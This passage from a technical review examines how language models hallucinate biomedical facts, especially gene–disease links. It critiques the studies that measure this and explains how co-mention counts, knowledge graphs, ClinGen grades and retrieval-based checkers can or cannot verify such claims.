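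The main opposing evidence comes from *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), which compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. Some tasks test reasoning, for example with nonsensical questions or multiple-choice questions whose options are all wrong. Others test memory, for example by asking for the title of the article with a given PubMed number. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones (95% confidence interval for the difference: 18.7 to 31.3 percentage points). The reported test statistic implies that the general model scored higher in 27 of the 28 possible pairings.

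The paper concludes that safety comes from reasoning ability and broad knowledge, "not from narrow optimization". The comparison can't establish this, because the general and medical models differ in much more than medical training. The general models the paper describes are recent commercial systems from OpenAI and Google. The medical ones include PMC-LLaMA, AlphaCare-13B and MedAlpaca-13B, which are adaptations of Meta's early Llama models.

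*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary models on 8,573 questions generated from biomedical papers. A program split each answer into single facts, and a model with web search checked them. In the Qwen-2 family, accuracy rose from 76% at 0.5 billion parameters to 89% at 7 billion, but only to 90% at 72 billion. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results of models with 13 billion parameters. Age looks more important, since MPT, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, scored 74%, 15 points below the Qwen-2 model of the same size from the following year.

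A third difference is instruction training. A model can't reliably reject all the options unless it can follow the instruction that allows it to, and BioGPT's results on GeneTuring show how badly a model can do when it doesn't follow the question. In the medical study, asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. The tasks therefore test skills in which the large general models are strongest, while naming the disease linked to an obscure gene depends more on knowledge.

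*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) argues that the gap between medical and general models can't reflect general ability, because medical models scored 88.7% on ordinary accuracy and general models 85.2%. Similar scores don't control for differences in the models' age or instruction training. But scores on gene questions differ widely. In SciHorizon-Gene, the medical model PMC-LLaMA averaged 28.1 and the general model GPT-4o averaged 56.1.

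A fairer test compares a biomedical model with a general model of the same family and size. SciHorizon-Gene includes three such pairs. The published averages for two of the general models leave out the Gene Ontology task, which makes those models' lead look bigger. The averages below therefore cover only tasks with scores for both models in a pair.

| General model and biomedical relative | General | Biomedical | Tasks on which the biomedical model did better |
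| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B | 47.7 | 44.9 | 3 of 7 |
| Mistral 7B and BioMistral 7B | 34.0 | 33.6 | 4 of 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Biomedical-LLaMA-3 8B | 44.6 | 36.8 | 2 of 7 |

The first two differences are small, and the third pair is not an exact match because the general model is a later release of Llama. All three biomedical models did better at describing where in the body a gene is active but worse at giving its full name, type and related proteins. Huang and colleagues suggest that biomedical papers and clinical notes contain too few of these structured details for a model to learn them.

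Outside genetics, training models on medical data has sometimes helped. Physicians rated 15.4% of answers from MedGemma 4B as inaccurate, compared with 18.5% for the general Gemma 3 4B, according to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which also notes that ratings can vary between physicians. On PhantomBench's invented medical terms, the results of medical training were mixed.

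The gap between MedGemma and the largest general models also depends on the test. In *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tasks, MedGemma averaged 78.5% and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80.2%. In the medical hallucination study, MedGemma's results ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6% even without a prompt to reason step by step.

Biomedical training therefore seems to have a small effect that depends on the model and the task. The 25-point gap is a good reason not to trust a model just because it is medical, but it is poor evidence that medical training causes hallucinations.

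### Why the rates cannot be pooled

An average of all these rates would be meaningless because the studies divide different things by different totals. They even disagree about whether "I don't know" is a good answer:

| Study | What it counts | What makes it an error | Treatment of "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shang and colleagues, gene–disease task | Answers that address the question | Naming none of OMIM's genes for the disease | Not an error, but no credit |
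| Hu and colleagues | Sentences | Any fact without evidence after about ten minutes | Does not arise within the essays |
| Huang and colleagues, hallucination test | Questions with no recorded answer | Any choice except "no right answer" | The equivalent choice is the only correct one |
| Seo and colleagues | Single facts | A model with web search judges the fact false | Excluded |

Whether a study counts individual facts or whole sentences can by itself change the rate it reports several-fold. Suppose a model writes "CACNA1C encodes part of a calcium channel, causes Timothy syndrome and causes asthma", and there is no evidence for the asthma claim. Seo and colleagues would split the sentence into three facts and score it as two-thirds correct, provided their checker rejected that claim. Hu and colleagues would count the whole sentence as unverified.

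Longer texts are more likely to contain at least one unverified sentence. The essays in Hu and colleagues' review averaged about 20 sentences, of which about two and a half were unverified. If every sentence independently had an 88% chance of passing, only about 7% of essays would have no unverified sentences. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in essays on difficult gene sets, but still far below 88%.

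Measured error rates also depend on how researchers choose their questions. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a test set with 131 prompts that its makers kept because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinated on every one. The set is useful for finding weaknesses, but the models' 100% error rate on it doesn't show how often they hallucinate on ordinary questions. The paper also uses "medical hallucination" as an umbrella term for seven categories, including unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions, which need not involve a false claim.

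Comparisons between models within one study are safer, as long as every model gets the same questions and scoring rules. Even GeneTuring doesn't fully meet this condition, because BioGPT had to complete sentences while the assistants answered questions.

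## Matching generated gene–disease pairs with databases and abstracts

The scientists who reviewed GPT-4's essays on gene sets spent up to about ten minutes on a sentence. A program can work much faster if it extracts only a gene and a disease from each sentence and looks for the same pair in databases or abstracts. Hamed and Rocha estimate that checking 5,000 generated pairs this way takes 30 to 50 minutes. Templated claims are likely to pass this test because they tend to name diseases that appear in a large share of the literature.

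### From a sentence to two identifiers

The program first extracts the gene and the disease, which in "PRCC is associated with kidney cancer" are PRCC and kidney cancer. It would extract the same pair from "PRCC protects against kidney cancer" or "PRCC is not associated with kidney cancer", so a match can't show which of the three sentences is true.

The next step, entity normalisation, replaces each name with a unique identifier so that synonyms count as the same gene or disease. ClinGen, for example, records each gene by its number in the official list of gene names and each disease by its number in Mondo, a disease vocabulary (Wright, Thaxton and colleagues, 2024, *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms*).

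This step is error-prone because many gene symbols have other meanings. Bányai, Trexler and Patthy (2022), in *Use of Publication Dynamics to Distinguish Cancer Genes and Bystander Genes*, calculated what share of the PubMed papers on each gene mention cancer. Among genes with more than 1,000 papers, PRCC had the highest share, at 97.7%. But PRCC is also the abbreviation for papillary renal cell carcinoma, a kidney cancer, and many of those papers were about the tumour. When Bányai and colleagues narrowed the search to the gene, they found practically no evidence that it drives cancer by itself. The cancer papers that are about the gene mention it only because it often fuses with another gene, TFE3, in tumours.

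A program that searched for the letters "PRCC" would count papers about papillary renal cell carcinoma, which has the same abbreviation, as evidence for the PRCC gene's link to that disease. The gene symbol HCCS causes the same problem, because papers on liver cancer abbreviate hepatocellular carcinomas as "HCCs". SLN is both a gene symbol and the abbreviation for sentinel lymph node, which surgeons examine to see whether a cancer has spread.

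An ambiguous gene symbol can also hide a real link. AR, the androgen receptor gene, is an established cancer gene, but only 19% of the papers that matched "AR" mentioned cancer. When Bányai and colleagues added "androgen" to the search, the share rose to 61% because the search no longer included papers that used "AR" to mean something else.

A program that matches names too loosely can assign a match where none exists. Hamed and Rocha mapped 10,000 symptoms generated by ChatGPT to the official terms in a symptom ontology, a controlled vocabulary with an identifier for each term. For each symptom, their program retrieved the 30 terms closest in meaning, and seven language models each chose the best one. Every symptom received a term, and Hamed and Rocha report that this reduced hallucination to zero. But a procedure that always chooses one of 30 terms would also assign a term to a symptom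 with no counterpart in the ontology. For 23% of the symptoms, at most three of the seven models agreed on a term.

### Comparing co-mentions with chance

With both identifiers, the program can look for the pair in curated databases such as OMIM and ClinGen. Many pairs have no record there. The program then counts the abstracts that mention both names, and compares the count with the number that would occur if the gene and the disease had nothing to do with each other:

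expected co-mentions = (gene abstracts × disease abstracts) / all abstracts

Suppose 400 abstracts mention a gene and 500,000 of the 38 million abstracts in a database mention a common disease. The disease appears in 1.3% of all abstracts, so by chance it should appear in about 1.3% of the gene's 400, or 5.3. If the program finds six, the count is close to chance. The result is very different for a rare disease with only 2,000 abstracts:

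| | Common disease | Rare disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstracts on the gene | 400 | 400 |
| Abstracts on the disease | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected co-mentions | 5.3 | 0.02 |
| Co-mentions found | 6 | 6 |
| Probability of six or more by chance | 43% | Less than one in a trillion |
| Probability of at least one by chance | 99.5% | 2% |

The counts are invented, and the probabilities assume that each co-mention occurs by chance, independently of the others. Six abstracts that mention the rare disease with the gene are strong evidence that the two appear together for a reason. That reason could still be an ambiguous symbol, as with PRCC, or a series of papers reporting that the gene is not involved.

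The last row is important for templated claims. If a checker accepts any pair whose names appear together in at least one abstract, almost any gene with 400 abstracts will pass when the disease is common.

The formula also depends on which papers count as "all abstracts". *Every gene can (and possibly will) be associated with cancer* (De Magalhães, 2022) reports that about 13% of publications in PubMed mention cancer (over 4 million of more than 30 million), compared with 24.4% of publications on genes. A gene with 400 papers should therefore have about 53 that mention cancer if the baseline is all of PubMed, but about 98 if it is papers on genes. If 80 of the 400 mention cancer, the gene would look linked to cancer by the first baseline and less linked than average by the second. The second is fairer because a paper on any gene is more likely to mention cancer than a paper on a topic such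 as hospital staffing.

### What "coverage" meant in two studies of ChatGPT

In *Fact-Checking Generative AI*, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 1,000 simulated abstracts about genes and diseases. Their program linked two terms if they occurred in the same abstract, and did the same for about 200,000 real abstracts from PubMed. In ten random samples of 250 simulated abstracts, 70% to 86% of the links also occurred in the real ones.

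Hamed and colleagues call this figure "link accuracy", but they compared the links without checking how either text described them. A simulated abstract in which a gene causes asthma would match a real one in which the same gene has no effect on asthma.

The matching was also loose for names of several words, because the program accepted any two adjacent words from the name as a match. This helps it recognise "female breast cancer" in a paper that just says "breast cancer", but two words such as "autosomal dominant" would match many unrelated inherited diseases.

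Only 36% to 49% of the links in each sample joined a disease and a gene. The rest joined two genes or two diseases, and Hamed and colleagues did not report the overlap for each type. Their breakdown also seems to contain a labelling error, because it lists 311 links between genes for one sample of real abstracts but only 16 genes, which can form at most 120 pairs.

In a second study, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, asked ChatGPT for the pairs directly. It generated 5,008 pairs of a disease and a gene, 2,625 of a disease and a drug, and 5,466 of a disease and a symptom. The researchers then searched collections of PubMed abstracts from three periods. They counted a pair as verified if both names appeared in at least one abstract, and stopped there. The table gives the percentage of pairs that met this condition, which they call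 coverage:

| Pair | 2009–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease and drug | 85.7 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| Disease and gene | 83.3 | 83.3 | 89.2 |
| Disease and symptom | 49.0 | 53.2 | 61.9 |

The study's abstract gives coverage of 89–91% for drugs and genes and 49–62% for symptoms. These ranges are not comparable, because the first covers only the latest period and the second covers all three. For genes alone, the range over the three periods is 83–89%. This range may be unreliable, because 83.26% appears for genes in two periods and again for a different kind of pair, which suggests a copying error.

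The symptom figure is lower mainly because ChatGPT often used everyday phrases, such as "sad mood" where the ontology has "depression", and an exact search missed them. A looser search would find more matches but could change the claim. For example, Hamed and colleagues list "seizures" for "febrile convulsion" as a mismatch, but a febrile convulsion is specifically a seizure brought on by fever.

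Coverage of 89% would be impressive if unrelated pairs were rarely covered. Suppose a collection holds 300,000 abstracts, of which 150 mention a certain gene and 6,000 a certain disease. By chance alone, three abstracts on average would mention both, and the probability of at least one is 95%. Hamed and colleagues could have measured chance coverage by shuffling their list, so that each disease was paired with a gene from another row, and running the same search. The original 89% would mean little if 80% of the shuffled pairs were also covered, but a lot if only 20% were. They reported no such comparison.

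Hamed and colleagues counted how many abstracts mentioned each pair. The average for genes was 214 in the latest period, but a few well-known pairs can raise an average considerably. Breast cancer and the gene ATM, for example, had about 9,000 co-mentions. Other pairs occurred in a single abstract, and Hamed and colleagues acknowledge that most of these may be coincidences. They nevertheless describe one of them, the drug lapatinib and non-small cell lung cancer, as "proven correct", citing the FDA's approval of lapatinib for breast cancer, a different disease.

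Three of the sample records in a preprint of the study by Hamed and colleagues pair a disease with a surprising drug: breast cancer with carbamazepine (an epilepsy drug), asthma with zidovudine (an HIV drug) and high cholesterol with fluoxetine (an antidepressant). The preprint doesn't give the coverage of these pairs. An abstract about epilepsy patients who later developed breast cancer would be enough to verify the first pair.

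Identifiers generated by a model also need checking. In the samples, ChatGPT gave hypertension the identifier DOID:9351, which the Disease Ontology uses for diabetes mellitus. The correct identifier is DOID:10763. A program that used ChatGPT's identifier would file a claim about hypertension under diabetes. Hamed and colleagues found that generated identifiers were often invalid or repeated, even though the disease names were mostly right. Gene names were less accurate, with 80% matching the reference list. Looking up each name separately is therefore safer than using the model's identifiers.

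### Screening claims against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as typed links, such as "inhibits" between a gene and a disease process. Unlike a co-mention count, it lets a program check the type of link as well as the pair.

Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, built a screening program called KnowHD. A language model splits a generated hypothesis and the reasoning behind it into individual claims. For each claim, KnowHD collects every link in the graph whose two ends both appear in the claim, and it can also retrieve PubMed abstracts. A language model then judges whether this material fully supports the claim. The hypothesis's groundedness score is the percentage of its claims that are supported.

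Xiong and colleagues tested models on facts they could not have memorised. They used the knowledge graph from PubTator, a text-mining tool that finds genes and diseases in papers, and selected pairs that were first linked in 2024 or later and reported by more than one article. They added pairs with no known link as controls. The gene–disease part has 268 pairs, of which 179 are linked. Models had to label each pair "stimulate", "inhibit" or "no relation".

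Without any sources, GPT-4o chose the right answer for 55% of the gene–disease pairs and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for 59%. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of claimed links that are real with the share of real links that the model claims, were 75% and 82%. Two Llama models had F1 scores of 79% and 83%. Xiong and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that models can identify likely connections but often get the type of relation wrong.

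These seemingly good scores are little evidence that the models could tell linked gene–disease pairs from unlinked ones. A program that claimed a link for every pair would score 80%, because two-thirds of the pairs are linked. Two of the four models scored lower than that, and the other two scored barely higher.

Groundedness scores helped to pick out correct answers. On questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61% of the time when it had both the graph and abstracts. Among its hypotheses with groundedness above 80%, 73% were right, but more than a quarter were still wrong.

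Xiong and colleagues also generated five hypotheses per question and kept the one with the highest groundedness. This was slightly less accurate than a majority vote when the model had no sources (59.8% versus 61.9%), but did better when the model had both sources.

In a separate test, two experts compared 54 pairs of free-form hypotheses, each with one high and one low score. They chose the better-grounded hypothesis 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The reported P value of 0.027 matches a one-sided test that treats the two experts' votes on each pair as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

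A hypothesis can also be convincing without matching the graph well. *HypoKG* (2026) describes 13,200 hypotheses that six models wrote about how certain enzymes might be connected to rare diseases. Hypotheses often scored highest on an expert-designed rubric when the model received only the enzyme and the disease, but they were less grounded in evidence than those written when the model also received the known biochemical steps linking the two.

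The graph may contain errors. *ANCHOR-RE* (2026), a paper on extracting relations from biomedical text, reports that extraction software often mistakes a co-mention for a meaningful relation. If such software built the graph, a match may show only that a text mentions the gene and disease together. Experts can build a more accurate graph by hand, but it will have more gaps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, describes a match as evidence of consistency with what the graph contains.

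### Nearly every gene has a cancer paper

Even a perfect record of the literature would support many gene–disease pairs. De Magalhães counted 17,371 human genes that PubMed papers cover. For 15,233 of these genes, or 87.7%, one or more of the papers mentioned cancer. All but three of the 4,186 genes with more than 100 publications had at least one that mentioned cancer.

A program that wrote "is associated with cancer" after every gene name would therefore pass a one-abstract test about 88% of the time. ChatGPT's gene–disease pairs passed such a test 83% to 89% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because ChatGPT named specific diseases and Hamed and colleagues searched smaller collections, but it shows that a model could score about as well without any information about individual genes.

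This also affects little-studied genes, though less often. If each paper on a gene has the average 24.4% chance of mentioning cancer, a gene with ten papers has a 94% chance of having at least one that mentions it. The true figure is probably lower because the chance varies between genes. Many of the genes without a cancer paper either encode olfactory receptors, which help detect smells, or help defend the body against microbes.

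Despite the article's title, De Magalhães points out that a co-mention is not by itself evidence of a causal link. According to Bányai and colleagues, papers that cite the article repeat its conclusion that every gene is relevant to cancer but leave out this caution. Bányai and colleagues also found that ambiguous gene symbols had distorted the data. IMPACT and ACHE, whose symbols are also English words, were among the genes with the most cancer papers.

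Bányai and colleagues propose measuring the share of a gene's papers that mention cancer. This share averaged 66% for 125 well-established cancer genes and 33% for bystander genes, which mutate in tumours without driving them. Measuring the share is a better test than looking for a single paper, because papers on any gene often mention cancer. The same approach would work for other diseases in templated claims, such as type 2 diabetes. A checker would ask whether the disease appears in a larger share of the gene's papers than is usual for a gene.

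The share of a gene's papers that mention cancer can still be misleading. TSHR, the gene for a receptor that controls the thyroid, is a well-known cancer gene, but only 20% of its papers mention cancer because most research on it concerns an overactive or underactive thyroid. A high share doesn't establish that a gene causes cancer either. The papers may mention cancer because doctors use the gene's protein as a tumour marker or because the gene affects how well a drug works.

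The share of BRAF papers that mention cancer was about 30% until 2002, then climbed to about 91% as other groups confirmed and extended the first discovery. For bystander genes, this share rises only slowly, as it does for neutral words such as "protein" and "cell". Bányai and colleagues argue that later papers don't mention a finding that fails to hold up, because researchers rarely publish negative results. A mistaken link may therefore have a few papers supporting it and none contradicting it.

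When researchers do publish a failed replication, the co-mention count goes up, because the paper names both the gene and the disease. This is a particular problem for candidate-gene studies, which test a few genes chosen in advance, often in small groups of patients. A small positive study followed by three large negative ones gives four co-mentions. Retracted articles and papers from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts, also count unless the program removes them. Checking a pair therefore requires assessing the quality of the evidence as well as counting co-mentions.

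### Using ClinGen's grades as a stricter test

For diseases that a change in a single gene can cause, ClinGen grades the link between gene and disease from "Definitive" down to "Refuted". Curators read the papers on a link and give points to each piece of evidence. They count genetic evidence from patients, families and comparisons with healthy people, and experimental evidence from biochemistry, cells and animals.

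The main difference between ClinGen points and a co-mention count is that the points are capped. Genetic evidence can contribute at most 12 of the 18 possible points. In an example from Wright and colleagues, curators collected 13.2 points from genetic evidence and the software counted 12. It also reduced 3 points from experiments on the gene's function to 2. Without these limits, a lot of weak evidence of one kind could give a link too high a grade. A hundred papers reporting the same change in gene activity would produce a high co-mention count but few ClinGen points.

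A link also can't rise from "Strong" to "Definitive" without replication. Curators flag contradictory evidence instead of scoring it, and the expert panel decides whether it is strong enough for a grade of "Disputed" or "Refuted". Experts can also move a calculated grade up or down by one level if they record their reasons.

For a generated sentence of the form "variants in gene X cause disease Y", a checker could read the grades as follows:

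| Result of the lookup | What it implies for the sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Definitive or Strong | Supported |
| Moderate | Some support, but too early to state as fact |
| Limited | Plausible, with too little evidence |
| No Known Disease Relationship | Unsupported in people, though an animal model may exist |
| Disputed | Somebody has published the claim, but the evidence doesn't hold up or conflicts |
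| Refuted | False |
| No record | Undecided |

A program has to read ClinGen's grade for each gene–disease link, because ClinGen keeps records of rejected links as well as accepted ones. If it checked only whether a record exists, it would accept the disputed link between CACNA1C and Brugada syndrome.

Projects differ in which grades of gene–disease link they accept. The Gene2Phenotype database uses the same grades, and *Curating genomic disease-gene relationships with Gene2Phenotype (G2P)* advises excluding disputed and refuted links from both research and clinical use. It excludes "Limited" links from clinical reports but describes them as potentially useful in research. *TREAT* describes a European project that accepted only "Definitive" and "Strong" links when choosing genes for newborn screening.

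*TREAT* used the combined gradings in GenCC and took the highest grade where organisations disagreed, so a link that one group grades "Strong" and another "Disputed" counts as strong. This may be reasonable for a first list of genes that people will review further, but reporting the disagreement would be safer when checking a model's claims.

The grades cover a small part of what models write about. By January 2024, ClinGen had published 2,480 classifications for 2,084 genes, about 12% as many genes as de Magalhães counted with a PubMed paper. GenCC's database is broader, with 5,668 genes according to *Gene2Phenotype*. Both cover inherited conditions caused by a single gene, so they can't be used to settle a claim that a common variant slightly raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, or that a gene is more active in tumours.

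### When a search finds nothing

In their 2023 study, Hamed and colleagues made a closed-world assumption. They treated the collection of abstracts as if it contained every fact, so a link missing from it counted as wrong. In the 2025 study, they dropped this assumption and described a pair without coverage as "yet to be verified".

The test by Xiong and colleagues shows why the second reading is better. They chose 179 linked gene–disease pairs that were not in the graph before 2023. A checker who used that earlier graph and treated missing links as false would have rejected all of them, although several papers soon reported each link. The controls have the same weakness, since "no relation" means only that the knowledge base had no link for those pairs. Some may turn out to be related, and a model that claimed those links would have been marked wrong for correct answers.

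Graphs also omit some published facts. When GPT-4o-mini wrote gene–disease hypotheses without sources, the graph alone supported 45% of the claims in its reasoning. Adding PubMed abstracts raised this to 79%. Roughly three-fifths of the claims that the graph alone did not support were therefore supported when the two sources were combined, as judged by the model that did the checking.

A record can be hard to find because databases divide up diseases differently. OMIM listed 11 conditions for the gene LMNA in September 2023. Before grading such a gene, a ClinGen panel decides which conditions are forms of one disease and which are separate. If the panel groups several under one name, a search for one of the narrower names may find nothing. Wright and colleagues report that ClinGen's website shows the associated terms that each classification covers, so a program could search those too.

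Databases also have gaps because panels need time to grade newly discovered disease genes. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate of about 200 new disease genes a year from one group of research centres. ClinGen also reviews older grades at intervals, except those already "Definitive" or "Refuted", so a stored copy of its database goes out of date.

An empty search is stronger evidence against a gene–disease link when the gene has been studied more. De Magalhães suggests that a gene with no link to cancer has probably not been studied enough and will most likely be linked to it later. Bányai and colleagues reply that this argument fails for heavily studied genes. Researchers have strong incentives to connect their gene with cancer, so if a gene has thousands of papers and few of them mention cancer, it is unlikely to be an important cancer gene.

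For the invented gene with 400 abstracts and the rare disease with 2,000, the expected count of co-mentions by chance is 0.02, and an unrelated pair would have none 98% of the time. A checker should therefore expect to find none for an unrelated pair, and also for a real link that nobody has studied yet. For the common disease, the expected count is 5.3, and an unrelated pair would have none only 0.5% of the time. If the search still finds none, the checker should first suspect a mistake in the names.

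## Trials of systems that search papers and judge a claim

Counting the papers that mention a gene and a disease together doesn't show whether those papers report a link or rule one out. A person or a program has to find and read the relevant papers to determine that. In trials, language models were fairly good at judging a claim when researchers supplied the right abstract. They were much worse at finding papers that contradict a claim, and they often accepted genetic evidence that expert curators had rejected.

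### Checking one sentence, step by step

Suppose a model writes, "Variants in CACNA1C cause bipolar disorder and Brugada syndrome." A checker first splits this into two claims, one for each disease, because the evidence may support only one of them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* explains that this matters for long answers because giving a model source documents doesn't by itself let anyone trace or correct each claim.

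When a sentence is split into separate claims, each claim has to keep details such as who it is about. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, give the example of a sentence about people with two copies of a variant in the gene HFE. It becomes one claim that 28.4% of the men have documented disease from iron overload, and another that 1.2% of the women do. A checker who dropped the sex from either claim would look for the wrong number.

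Next, the checker writes queries. PubMed normally looks for papers that contain every word of a query, so pasting a whole sentence may return nothing. A short query such as "CACNA1C bipolar disorder" works better. The checker should also try the gene's other names and search for contrary evidence, for instance by adding "benign" to the query about Brugada syndrome. From each relevant abstract, the checker copies the sentence that most directly addresses the claim, so a reader can find it.

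The checker then labels each paper. Several real papers on CACNA1C name the right gene but do not support the claim that its variants cause bipolar disorder:

| Paper | What it reports | Where the match breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The association study of 4,387 patients | A common variant is linked to bipolar disorder | Supports "are associated with" but not "cause" |
| *CACNA1C hypermethylation is associated with bipolar disorder* | Chemical marking of the gene differs in patients | Methylation isn't a variant, and the illness or its treatment may have changed it |
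| Zhu and colleagues' pooled analysis | A common variant and schizophrenia | Different disease |
| Reports on the variants G406R and G402S | These variants cause Timothy syndrome | Causal evidence, but for a different disease |

The direction of an effect also matters when judging a claim. The study of 4,387 patients linked the common variant to a higher risk of bipolar disorder. If the model had written that the variant protects against the disorder, the study would contradict the claim, even though the two would share most of their important words.

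For Brugada syndrome, the checker has to weigh conflicting papers. The reports from 2007 and 2010 support the claim as written, so a checker who only counted papers might accept it. ClinGen's panel disputes the link because several reported variants proved too common in the general population.

When a conflict is unresolved, the final report should cite both sides. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, includes a sample answer that does this. The answer cites PubMed records 38145836 and 21079167 for the statement that most studies link enlarged tonsils to misaligned teeth, then record 19282036 for a study that found no such link.

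The corrected sentence about CACNA1C might be, "Common variants in CACNA1C are associated with bipolar disorder; a link with Brugada syndrome is disputed." *When fluency outpaces provenance* suggests asking whether each cited source exists, supports the specific claim, and is adequate for the reader's purpose. For example, a laboratory choosing genes for a diagnostic test needs stronger evidence than a researcher looking for ideas.

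### An automated check that went wrong

The program *SciClaims* (Ortega and Gómez-Pérez, 2025) carries out most of these steps automatically. A small Llama 3 model extracts claims from a text, rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, and compares them with abstracts from a search. It labels each abstract as supporting the claim, refuting it, or not containing enough information to judge it.

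One demonstration text comes from a paper on ALDH1, a marker of cancer stem cells, in triple-negative breast cancer. The passage refers to the researchers' earlier work "in cell lines and animal models". SciClaims extracted from it the claim that cancer stem cells are more common in people with this cancer, dropping the mention of cell lines and animals before the search began.

The search found a real paper reporting that markers of cancer stem cells are more common in the normal tissue next to these tumours. SciClaims labelled the claim "SUPPORT" with a score of 99.94%. The claim may well be true, but this paper is poor evidence for it because the finding is about normal cells and the claim is about cancer cells. The score measures the model's confidence in its label, and a reader could easily mistake it for the probability that the claim is true.

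SciClaims searches 4.7 million abstracts from 2000 to 2022, each with at least three highly influential citations. The citation requirement should raise the average quality of the evidence, but it probably excludes many papers on little-studied genes and many failed replications. The interface hides results labelled "not enough information", so a user who enters an unsupported claim may see no warning.

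### How much does searching help?

Several research groups test their systems on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims that experts wrote and paired with abstracts. Its three labels are SUPPORT, CONTRADICT and NOT ENOUGH INFO. The last means only that the paired abstracts don't settle the claim, though another paper might. In HealthFC, a set of claims from health fact-checking articles, the same label means that no evidence exists or that the evidence conflicts.

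Saglain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, used 100 SciFact claims to compare four ways of checking. The tests used two small Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in these set-ups:

- Closed-book: the model had no sources.
- One search: a program removed common words from the claim, sent the rest to PubMed as a query and gave the model the top five abstracts.
- Own queries: the model wrote its own PubMed queries, with up to four searches per claim.
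- Right abstracts: the model received the abstracts that SciFact pairs with the claim.

Each table cell gives the result for Gemini 3.1, then Gemini 3.5. The last two columns are calculated from Saglain's published percentages.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Correct out of 64 SUPPORT or CONTRADICT claims | Correct out of 36 NOT ENOUGH INFO claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-book | 55%, 59% | 53, 53 | 2, 6 |
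| One search | 53%, 49% | 27, 20 | 26, 29 |
| Own queries | 62%, 62% | 50, 47 | 12, 15 |
| Right abstracts | 86%, 79% | 58, 48 | 28, 31 |

Searching once with the words of the claim did not improve accuracy. The search found one of SciFact's abstracts for only 4 of the 64 claims that had a verdict. The models therefore received mostly irrelevant papers and answered NOT ENOUGH INFO for 59% and 70% of all claims, although that was the correct answer for 36%.

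When the models wrote their own queries, they found a SciFact abstract about three times as often, for 19–20% of the 64 claims. They used short queries such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", and could correct a misspelled name that would have made a literal search fail. But they often answered after one search, for 71% and 55% of the claims, although they could have run four.

With only 100 claims, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 62% accuracy is 52–71%, and none of the differences among the first three set-ups is statistically significant. For example, when Gemini 3.1 wrote its own queries, it correctly judged 13 claims that it got wrong closed-book, but it misjudged 6 that it got right closed-book. If the two set-ups were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time.

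Supplying the right abstracts significantly improved results, by 24 and 17 percentage points over the models' own searches. Saglain concludes that retrieval, rather than reasoning, is the main bottleneck. The counts in the table make this less certain, because 16 points of each gap come from the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. A model that searches all of PubMed may find another paper that settles such a claim, but the scoring would still count its verdict as wrong. Saglain acknowledges that some apparent errors may reflect newer or different evidence.

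On the claims with a verdict, Gemini 3.5 did worse with the right abstracts (48 correct) than with no sources (53). The result without sources may be high because SciFact has been public since 2020 and the models were trained on its claims. The models also rarely abstained, which helps only when a claim has a verdict. If they did the same on a templated claim that no study addresses, they would give an unsupported verdict.

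### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

Saglain also checked the papers that the models cited. In the closed-book set-up, the models gave 335 PubMed identifiers, and 327 of them belonged to real papers. A third model, given each claim with the cited paper's title and abstract, classified only 3 of the 327 as relevant. For example, a citation for a claim about headache and cognitive impairment led to a paper titled "Improving access to appointments at Laurie Pike Health Centre".

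PubMed identifiers are ordinary numbers, so an invented number in the right range will usually belong to some paper. Checking that the identifier exists therefore gives almost no protection against invented references. Checking existence is more useful when a reference gives a title and authors, because the whole reference can be fictitious, as in some of the published papers covered by Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026).

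When the models wrote their own queries, the same judge rated 67% of their citations relevant. The models rarely cited a paper they hadn't retrieved. The judge counted a paper as relevant if it studied the things and the relationship in the claim, so a relevant paper could still contradict the claim or fail to settle it.

SourceCheckup, a program from Wu and colleagues, tests whether the sources cited in an answer support it. It splits the answer into statements and compares each one with every cited source. A statement passes if at least one source supports it, and the answer passes only if all its statements do.

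In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sources cited by seven models supported the models' statements, using 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements lacked support in the cited sources, and nearly half of the answers had at least one such statement. The test doesn't assess whether the sources are reliable, so a statement copied from an unreliable web page would pass.

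In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4 with web search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions based on a Reddit forum. The Reddit questions are more open-ended and often need several sources. A sentence that combines a gene's function, its variants and a disease may be hard to support for the same reason.

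### Training a model to search

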